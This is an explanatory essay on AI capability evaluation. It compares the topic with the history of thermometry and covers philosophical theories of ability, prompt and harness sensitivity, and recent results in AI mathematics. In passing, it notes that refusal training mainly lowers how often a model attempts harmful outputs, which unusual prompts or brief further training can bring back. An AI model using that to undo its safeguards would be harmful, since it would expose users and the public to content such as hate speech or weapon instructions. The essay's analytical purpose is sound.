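# What can AI do? Why AI capabilities are hard to define and measure

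## The question, and how physics answered a similar one

The capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system are the things it can do, such as translating a contract, finding the fault in a program or proving a theorem. Companies publish test scores with the systems they release, governments write special rules for the most capable ones, and researchers plot the scores over time to see how fast the technology is improving. Finding out what a system can do is called capability evaluation. It has produced many tests but no agreed unit for the results, and people who look at the same scores often disagree about what AI can do.

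A typical claim about AI is that "this model can do graduate physics." Suppose someone tested the model on a hundred exam questions and it answered most of them correctly. The claim still leaves out nearly everything a second person would need to check it or to predict how the model would do on another question.

To begin with, it leaves out what the examiner tested. A *model* is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. People usually test a *system*, which is the model together with its instructions, the tools it may use, a limit on computing time and a *harness*, the software that feeds the model its task, runs its tool calls and collects its answer. A problem with a difficult integral is a different test for a model that has to write out every step in words than for the same model in a harness that lets it run a computer algebra program,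 yet "this model" could refer to either setup.

"Graduate physics" also covers many different tasks, including problem sets, qualifying examinations, repairing a vacuum pump and, eventually, writing a thesis. A claim like this is usually based on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which includes only tasks that its makers could write down and mark. Testing only those tasks does little harm with people, since a student who passes the qualifying examination has usually learned much of the rest along the way, but we can't assume the same of a machine.

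The result of a test depends on whether the system had one attempt or fifty, ten seconds or ten hours, and a textbook or none. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, and "can" might mean nine times in ten or once in a hundred. The result also depends on how the answers are graded. A program that compares the last line with an answer key will accept a correct number that came from bad physics. A professor who reads the derivation might reject it, and two professors might disagree.

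*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions, as opposed to what it tends to do. A system that could write out a full derivation may give only two lines containing a mistake when asked casually, or may decline to answer because its makers trained it to be cautious. Those responses reveal only a tendency. A good result shows that the system has the capability, unless it was lucky or had seen the answers, but a bad result may mean only that nobody asked in the right way.

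### An answer from thermodynamics

Compare the question of what a heat engine can do. A heat engine is any machine that takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into mechanical work and gives off the rest to something cold; the steam turbine in a power station is one. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work such a machine could possibly get out of a given amount of heat. For an engine working between a hot temperature T₁ and a cold temperature T₂, physicists now write the answer as

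maximum efficiency = 1 − T₂/T₁

with both temperatures in kelvins, the scale that starts at absolute zero. An engine between 600 K (327 °C) and 300 K (27 °C) can therefore turn at most 1 − 300/600 = 50% of its heat into work. In FAMU-FSU's *Carnot Efficiency*, a page of engineering course notes, the same formula gives 62.5% for a typical steam plant with its boiler at 800 K and its cooling tower at 300 K.

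A heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between. Carnot's ideal engine is reversible, which means it can run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold side to the hot side, as a refrigerator does. Suppose somebody built a more efficient engine between the same two temperatures. Its work could drive Carnot's engine backwards, and because the new engine gets more work from each unit of heat, the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside work. Nobody has ever seen that happen, and the second law of thermodynamics rules it out. So no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one between the same temperatures, and all reversible engines between those temperatures are equally efficient, whether they run on steam, air or a fluid no one has tried.

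The formula gives only an upper limit on efficiency. Real engines lose heat and suffer friction, so someone has to run a particular engine and measure it to learn how far below the limit it falls. But the limit also applies to engines that nobody has built yet, and it is precise enough to expose mistakes. An inventor who reports 55% efficiency for an engine running between 600 K and 300 K, where the limit is 50%, has almost certainly made a measurement error.

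No one can similarly take two measured properties of an AI system and calculate a limit on how well it will do in next year's graduate physics examination. Scaling laws are the closest equivalent in AI research. They relate the computing power used in training to a model's error in predicting text, so they can forecast that error but not how well the model will solve physics problems.

### How temperature became a quantity

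The engine formula works only if temperatures are numbers and dividing one by another makes sense. For most of history neither was true. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang described how this changed in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Two guides to it are Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) and New York University's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes that include many of Chang's tables.

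People first judged temperature by touch, which distinguishes hot from cold fairly well but not consistently. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water will feel cooler to the first hand than to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid that expands with heat and has no numbers on it, is more consistent and can show that the water is the same temperature throughout. But people's only reason to trust thermoscopes at first was that they mostly agreed with touch.

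To put numbers on the tube, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that two makers in different cities could mark the same point on their scales. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". People tried using a candle flame, the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, blood heat (Isaac Newton's choice in 1701), and the hottest water a person could bear to hold a hand in.

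Melting ice and boiling water became the standard fixed points for thermometers, but the boiling point was hard to establish. According to Granados Mateo, when the Royal Society in London set up a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure accounted for part of the difference, and the committee recommended a standard pressure. The vessel mattered too. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.232 °C in glass and at 100.000 °C in metal, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the boiling point to 100.000 °C.

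Jean-André De Luc of Geneva suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Henry Cavendish, a member of the committee, proposed holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. François Marcet later found that when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C. Even this method works only because ordinary air is dusty. John Aitken discovered around 1880 that without dust, steam can cool below its normal condensation point and not condense. Fixed points, in Chang's phrase, "must be manufactured", and thermometry ended up with a recipe for doing so that covered the pressure, the vessel and the position of the bulb.

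Two fixed points set two marks on a thermometer's tube, but the readings in between depend on the liquid. Suppose a maker divides the space from ice to steam into a hundred equal parts. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26, according to NYU's notes. The readings differ because each liquid expands unevenly in its own way, and at most one of the thermometers can be right.

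It is hard to find out which one, because the problem is circular. We want to know a quantity X, the temperature, but can observe only Y, the height of a liquid. To get from Y to X, we need the law that connects them, X = f(Y). To discover that law by experiment, we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which we don't have. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law).

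De Luc tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing point and at the boiling point. He reasoned that the mixture should be exactly halfway between the two, which is 40 on a scale with 80 degrees between them. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was best. But the test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted. The experiment therefore could not rule out René-Just Haüy's theory of heat, which put the true temperature of the mixture below 40, or John Dalton's, which put it above.

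In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by using a weaker test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. An oil bath can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type must at least give the same reading in the same bath, even if they are built slightly differently. Regnault called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5° and another made of ordinary glass read 354.0°. Air thermometers, which work by the pressure of air in a closed bulb, passed. Two of them, filled with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3° of each other up to about 340°.

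The test is appealing because it needs hardly any theory of heat, but it may not single out one type of thermometer. If two types had each passed but disagreed with each other, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. This happened to a mild degree with a thermometer filled with sulphurous acid gas (sulphur dioxide), which read almost 3° lower than the air thermometer at around 320°. The test showed that air thermometers were the most consistent available, but it did not prove that air expands evenly.

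William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, found this unsatisfying in principle. The air thermometer was the best instrument of the day, but its scale still depended on the behaviour of one particular gas. In October 1848, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, Thomson called it "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". According to Carnot's theory, the work that an ideal engine gets from heat depends on the two temperatures and not on the substance inside, so this relationship could be used to define a scale. Thomson proposed that one degree should be the drop in temperature through which a unit of heat yields a set amount of work, the same everywhere on the scale. The new scale was defined to match the air thermometer at 0° and 100° but differed elsewhere, so that 200° on the air thermometer was about 180° on Thomson's scale.

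This first attempt did not last. Carnot had assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel, and James Joule convinced Thomson that some of the heat turns into work. In 1854 Thomson proposed the definition that physicists kept. Run an ideal engine between two bodies. If it takes in heat Q₁ from the hot one and gives off heat Q₂ to the cold one, then the temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heats:

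T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

The work is the difference, Q₁ − Q₂. Dividing it by the heat taken in gives the efficiency, (Q₁ − Q₂)/Q₁, which equals 1 − T₂/T₁, the engine formula. The formula is simple because of how Thomson chose the temperature scale, but all ideal engines working between the same two bodies have the same efficiency whatever scale is used.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so physicists still needed an instrument to apply the definition. Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much they cooled. An ideal gas would not cool at all, so the cooling showed how far a real gas thermometer deviated from the absolute scale. For air, the correction was less than half a degree at 300 °C, according to the table in NYU's notes. The calculation used ordinary thermometer readings in place of the absolute temperatures it was meant to find. This circularity is tolerable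 because, when the correction is small, an error in calculating it is smaller still, and one can repeat the calculation with the corrected readings. Chang calls this method epistemic iteration. Each round uses standards known to be imperfect to build better ones, which may then take precedence over the originals.

Philosophers disagree about whether all this discovered temperature or partly made it. Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose a standard liquid. Realists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, that accuracy, error and better instruments are hard to make sense of unless there is a true value to get closer to. Chang, somewhere in the middle, holds that an abstract concept has no numerical values until people have successfully tied it to physical procedures. The dispute made less difference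 in the laboratory than one might expect, because a Machian and a realist could both see that Regnault's mercury thermometers had failed.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The skin, the Celsius thermometer and the kelvin support different kinds of statement, and the standard vocabulary for the differences comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) suggested that they were arguing over the meaning of the word "measurement". There are several kinds of measurement, and they differ in how much one can change the numbers on a scale and still have it serve its purpose.

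| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Everyday examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any change that keeps the order | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Also how many times as much | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, duration, kelvins |

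(Stevens had a fourth kind, the nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

The finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the runner in second place was a hundredth of a second behind the winner or a full minute. Celsius temperatures do show the size of differences, but 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because zero on that scale is only the point where ice melts. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, a difference of 10%. Ignoring this can give badly wrong answers. The engine from earlier has a maximum efficiency of 50%, but putting its temperatures into the formula in Celsius gives 1 − 27/327, or 92%, and using Fahrenheit gives 87%.

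Equal marks on an instrument do not guarantee an interval scale either. The air thermometer and Thomson's scale of 1848 both have evenly numbered degrees and rank all bodies in the same order from coldest to hottest, but temperature differences that are equal on one scale can be unequal on the other. Choosing between the two sets of intervals requires a reason from outside the numbers.

Even averages are unreliable with ordinal numbers. The Mohs scale of hardness ranks ten minerals from talc (1) to diamond (10), and each scratches the ones below it. *Hard headedness* (2014), a text on measurement, lists these ranks beside a second series of hardness numbers with very unequal steps, in which calcite goes from 3 to 9, quartz from 7 to 100, topaz from 8 to 200 and diamond from 10 to 1,500. On the Mohs scale, quartz and topaz have a higher average (7.5) than diamond and calcite (6.5). The second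 series reverses this result, with averages of 150 for quartz and topaz and about 755 for diamond and calcite. Both series keep the minerals in the same order, but which pair has the higher average depends on the spacing between the numbers, which the scratch test doesn't measure.

Stevens thought that most of the widely used scales in psychology, including intelligence tests, were ordinal, and that strictly speaking their scores should not be averaged. But he admitted that averaging them often leads to fruitful results, and he saw no good in banning it. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* reports that researchers in psychology, sociology, economics and medicine routinely average ordinal scores, even though methodologists denounce the practice. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject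 Stevens's classification as a guide to data analysis. They have a point if the scale types are treated as strict rules, but the types still work well as a warning. If a conclusion would reverse under another numbering that fits the evidence equally well, the evidence does not support it.

### A standard for measures of AI

By the late nineteenth century, temperature had four things that the claim about graduate physics lacks. A theory explained what the numbers meant and why it made sense to divide one by another. Instruments of different construction agreed, or differed by amounts that physicists could calculate. Anyone could reproduce the fixed reference points by following a set procedure. (Metrologists have since replaced these points with a firmer standard, which defines the kelvin by fixing the value of a physical constant.) And physicists could use two temperatures to calculate the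 maximum efficiency of an engine that had not been built yet. It is reasonable to look for these things in any measure of AI capability, though a measure that has only some of them can still support some kinds of claim.

This is a high standard, and plenty of useful measurement does not meet it. Physical scientists still use the Mohs scale, which is too coarse to tell one grade of steel from another but can separate diamond from glass, and that is enough for someone sorting minerals in the field. People also measured temperature sensibly for long periods without good foundations. The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know the heat of kilns far too hot for any mercury thermometer, so he measured how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. Critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU's summary, Chang judged each of those methods to be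 as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and thought the main thing in their favour was that they agreed with each other.

It is fairer to compare today's AI tests with the thermometers of Halley's time, when every workshop had its own marks, than with the modern kelvin. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, but allows that its measurement may be at a similar stage. If so, the history of temperature gives some reason to hope for such a scale, though perhaps not soon. Thomson's second definition came 161 years after Halley's complaint, and the theory that finally settled the matter came out of the study of steam engines, which hardly existed when Halley wrote in 1693.

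## What it means to say that a system can do something

The word "can" is harder to define than it looks. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, mostly because of free will. Whether a person could have acted otherwise depends on what it takes to be able to do something one doesn't do. Their theories were about people, but the counterexamples to those theories closely resemble cases that arise in testing machines.

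### Trying, succeeding and getting lucky

The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis, which David Hume sketched in 1748 and G. E. Moore developed in 1912. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states it, a person is able to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried to. This explains how someone sitting in a chair can have the ability to walk, and it separates people who can't do something from people who won't. By the same test, a chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email is able to write a convincing one if it would do so if it tried.

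In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a case that the analysis gets wrong. Someone offers a bowl of red sugar balls to a person who has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose to, so it seems false that they are able to take one. The analysis can also miss an ability that someone has. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it isn't true that she would have made it if she had tried, because she did try, but she still has the ability to sink easy putts.

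Luck also makes it hard to define what being able to do something means. Anthony Kenny argued against a rival theory, which says that being able to do something just means that doing it is possible, given certain facts about the person and the situation. He imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and could never repeat it. Whatever somebody has done was possible, so the theory implies that this player is able to hit the bullseye.

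If being able to do something only meant having some chance of doing it, computers would count as able to do far too much. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any theorem. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the chance that it will produce a particular 100-token text is about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can do mathematics just because it could possibly produce a proof.

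Defenders of the conditional analysis can answer the golfer example by distinguishing general from specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, since nothing prevents the player from serving. At home without a racquet, the same player has only the general ability. On this defence, the golfer lacked the specific ability to make that putt at that moment but still had the general ability.

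The distinction is useful for AI. Suppose a company puts a perfect filter around a model, so that no instructions for making a weapon reach a user. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to write the instructions but lacks the ability as deployed. A customer mostly needs to know what the deployed system can do, while a government worried that someone will steal the model and run it without the filter needs to know about the general ability. The two can honestly give opposite answers when asked whether the model can write the instructions.

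### Ability as a proportion of successes

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, replaced the single imagined attempt with a large number of them. In simplified form, a person is able to do A if and only if

(situations in which they intend to do A and do it) ÷ (situations in which they intend to do A) ≥ a sufficient proportion

where the count covers all the relevant possible situations, including ones that never happen. The golfer sinks nearly all such putts across those situations, so she has the ability in spite of her miss. The darts player hits the bullseye in hardly any. For people like Lehrer's, who never form the intention, Jaster adds a requirement that there be some relevant situations in which the person does intend to act.

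On this view, ability comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. A 40% success rate is very good for a basketball player shooting three-pointers but unacceptable for a surgeon performing routine operations.

The view suits machines rather well, because testers can actually create some of the possible situations. They can give a model the same exam a thousand times and wipe its memory after each attempt, which nobody can do with a student.

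A system's success rate depends on which situations somebody decides are relevant and how much each one counts, so no single rate is its "real" ability. A model might add any two numbers of up to ten digits correctly and always fail on longer ones. Because almost all whole numbers have more than ten digits, it would get practically none of all possible sums right, but nearly 100% of the sums people actually ask about.

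### What trying means for a language model

Jaster's formula counts only the situations in which someone intends to act, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Harding and Sharadin keep the idea of trying but define it in a way that doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions.

They begin by defining the model as only the trained network, which scores every token that might come next. They treat the method of splitting text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, and the *prompt* (the tester's wording of the question) as background conditions, like the light in the room where an expert examines a vase. They admit that the boundary between the model and these conditions is largely conventional.

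The tester must also define what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, the queries are pairs of numbers and a success is an output equal to their sum. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in the field then say a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. This definition deals with the cases of the golfer and UNIFORM, but not with coincidence.

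Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Less artificial cases are common. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on questions they wrote so that these rules gave wrong answers. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

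So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model is able to do X if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across queries: *if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X*. They call this "trying" for short, and nothing depends on whether it deserves the name. To test for it, one changes the question and watches the answer:

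1. The answer should change when the question changes in a way that matters. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding should no longer answer 57.
2. The answer should stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34".

The model told to answer 57 fails the first test. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second, even if it happened to answer 57. A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34, however the tester words the question, and 57 to 24 + 34, it seems to be trying to add but getting the sums wrong.

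To test for a capability this way, evaluators run the model on many queries under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs on which it wasn't trying, and measure how often the rest succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

The account helps explain what happens when companies train a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then produces hate speech far less often, but an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring it back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, while its success rate when it does try stays about the same. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step, by contrast, raises the success rate of its attempts.

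Giving two models the same prompts can make a comparison unfair, because the same wording may suit one and hamper the other. Harding and Sharadin would instead give each model the conditions under which it does best. They also require that the model be trying to do the task, which rules out prompts that contain the answer, because a model that copies an answer isn't trying to work it out. Liang and colleagues used the same prompts for every model in HELM, a large comparison of language models published in 2022, even though they accepted that tailored prompts would have given better results and might have changed the ranking.

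HELM's choice to give every model the same prompts is easier to defend than Harding and Sharadin allow. Nobody can try every prompt, so if testers search for each model's best conditions, the results partly depend on how hard they search, and they will probably search harder with a model they know well. Uniform prompts are also a reasonable way to compare models for a user who doesn't tailor anything, though they don't show what each model is capable of.

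### Weak points in the account

The test for trying can discard too many wrong answers. Suppose a model takes 100 addition questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 wrong answers, 30 change when the tester rewords the question. By the second rule the model wasn't trying on those 30, so its score rises from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 70, or 86%. The model may have been doing something other than adding on those questions, or it may have been trying and failing, like a nervous pupil who is bad at sums and gives a different wrong answer each time. Harding and Sharadin partly address this problem by warning that the evidence is weaker when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. Reporting the share of discarded questions next to the score would address it further.

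For some tasks, the test hardly works. In translation, for example, almost any change to the text matters, so there is nothing to hold constant. Nor can any test of behaviour distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept both limits and expect researchers will sometimes have to look at the computations inside the model.

Lehrer's sugar-ball problem also arises for language models. If training worked so perfectly that a model would never try to produce hate speech under any prompt, most people would say that it had lost the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true of it. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that sentence has a definite truth value. They suggest a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some action "practically available" to the agent would lead to success. For a language model, Harding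 and Sharadin would measure availability by how probable the output is. This seems right, but it requires a threshold for how probable the output must be. Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this approach shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

Saying that a system can do something "reliably" requires a threshold for how often it must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how language models learn to reason, counts a task as within a model's capability when the chance of solving it, on a fixed computing budget, is at least δ, a threshold between 0 and 1 that separates stable success from lucky guesses. The right value of δ depends on how bad a failure would be, or in dangerous cases how bad a success would be, rather than on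 anything about the model. A bank might want a payment system to work 99.99% of the time, while one success in a thousand attempts could be too many when the task is to write instructions that could help someone make a pathogen. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that, for harmful capabilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

Whether a system counts as capable also depends on what its reliability is measured over. Suppose one model always solves the same half of an examination and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every question. Both average 50%. If δ is 0.9, the first model is capable of half the questions and the second of none. Yet if each model gets ten independent attempts per question and someone picks out any correct answer, the first still scores 50%, while the second rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. *Data and Evaluation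 Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over a "slice", a group of test questions with similar features, instead of judging single questions. This is closer to what people usually mean by an ability, but the tester has to decide which questions are similar.

### Competence and performance

Interpreting a system's failures takes as much care as interpreting its successes. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, including slips and false starts. For example, a speaker who muddles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar.

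Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to AI. Machines that approach human accuracy still make mistakes that no person would make, and Firestone asks when these mistakes reveal a deep difference in capacity and when they are only superficial. A test may limit the performance of machines more than that of people, or the reverse.

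There are many ways for a model to fail a question it is able to answer. The question may be ambiguous, randomness in the model's output may occasionally produce a wrong answer, or the grading program may mark a correct answer wrong. The last seems to have happened to GPT-4, whose score on a coding task dropped between two versions. People took the drop as a sign that the model was getting worse, but Harding and Sharadin trace it to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the grading program could not handle.

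*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias known as anthropofabulation. If a model's reasoning errors show that it can't reason, similar errors by people should show that they can't either.

People can excuse any failure by saying that the model has the ability but the test was unsuitable. This excuse is useful only if it leads to another test. For example, someone who blames the formatting around a model's code can remove the formatting and run the code again. If the model still fails after testers have reworded the question, given it more time and marked the answers by hand, it becomes hard to believe that it has a hidden ability, although an untried prompt might still reveal one.

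### One success: the unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. A row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no way of arranging the points could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1.

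The model proved that some arrangements don't. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ (unrelated to the threshold above) is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, or about 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. Erdős's grid treats points as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces these with a sequence of increasingly rich number systems.

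The proof settles some claims. The unit distance conjecture is false, no matter who or what found the proof. Nine mathematicians checked it and published a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The proof also shows that an AI model can solve a prominent open problem, in the sense that one has done so. This single case refutes the claim that no AI could, just as a counterexample refuted Erdős's conjecture.

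This success was not luck either. A long proof fails if any essential step is wrong, so blind guessing has about as much chance of producing a correct one as UNIFORM does. The model also could not have memorised the answer, since nobody had one. One success at a task like this is much better evidence of ability than one bullseye, because explanations other than ability are much less likely.

The result is weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say in its announcement how many. If a model has a chance *p* of solving each of *N* problems independently, its chance of solving at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1% chance on each of 100 problems, this is about 63%. A model with a low success rate can therefore still produce a spectacular result from a long list of problems. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians,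 observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics up to then had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing time. That is the right way to find the success rate for this problem, but it can't give the rate for others.

The proof also doesn't show that the model could have done everything that went into the published result. What a model can do is a separate question from what people can do with it. The model produced the mathematics in one go, but according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model and two colleagues verified the proof. People then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

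It is harder to say how far the success extends to other problems. Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news as a proof that Erdős was right, and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because one can imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until something works. Thomas Bloom pointed out that a human discoverer would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, believe in generalising the old grid and know a specialised part of number theory. The model met all four conditions, which few people do. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman said that AI can keep going for longer than mathematicians, and in more treacherous territory, "without getting overwhelmed".

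Gowers proposed a way to compare the difficulty of problems, based on the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could in principle try all 2^*k* possible series. "Look for a counterexample" might take a single bit, or somewhat more when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed a fairly short series, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a longer one. If so, the disproof showed in May 2026 that AI could solve famous problems whose proofs can be reconstructed from a short series of hints, but left open whether it could solve those that require a long one. If AI did have that limit, Gowers did not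 expect it to last. Gowers thought any remaining advantage of human mathematicians would probably be in efficiency, and that even this would be difficult to demonstrate.

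## How results depend on the way the system is run

How often a model solves a problem like Erdős's depends on how much computing time it gets. Before testing, the tester also has to word the prompt, decide whether to include worked examples, choose the tools and the harness, set a budget and decide how many attempts count. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between rival models, so a score describes a system run in a particular way, not just the model. Getting a system to perform as well as it can is called *elicitation*, and much of it consists of finding good settings.

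### Prompts, examples, tools and further training

The format of a question can change how accurately a model answers it. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues gave language models the same questions in many equivalent formats, changing only details such as capital letters, spacing and the colon after a heading. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by 76 percentage points between formats. Using larger models or adding examples did not eliminate these differences.

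That was a worst case, on a model that is weak by today's standards. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times per wording. Changing "please" to "I order you" raised accuracy a lot on some questions and lowered it a lot on others, but hardly changed the average. So the total score on a long test can be fairly stable even if the answer to a particular question depends on its wording.

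Including worked examples in the prompt used to be a standard way to get better results. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020 on guessing the last word of a passage, it got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. But in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that examples consistently made its reasoning model R1 perform worse. A tester who still included them would have underrated R1.

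Tools can eliminate some kinds of mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, and 99.5% when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned against comparing the second score with those of models without tools.

Further training can also change results quickly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained an open model on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 8 out of 30 to 15, and then to 17 when they made it keep reasoning after it would have stopped. It is hard to say whether the training created an ability or brought out an existing one. A thousand problems seem too few to teach much mathematics, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already. For someone worried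 about who might get hold of the model, this distinction matters less than how quickly the training raised its score.

Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after its original training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For most of the methods, including better prompts, tools and harnesses, a developer would have needed over five times as much computing power in the original training to get the same improvement. For some, it would have taken over twenty times as much. Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

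### The same games in two harnesses

The harness made an unusually large and well-documented difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped at 1. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, so a total of 70% does not mean that the system finished 70% of the games. No leading model reached 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

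By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

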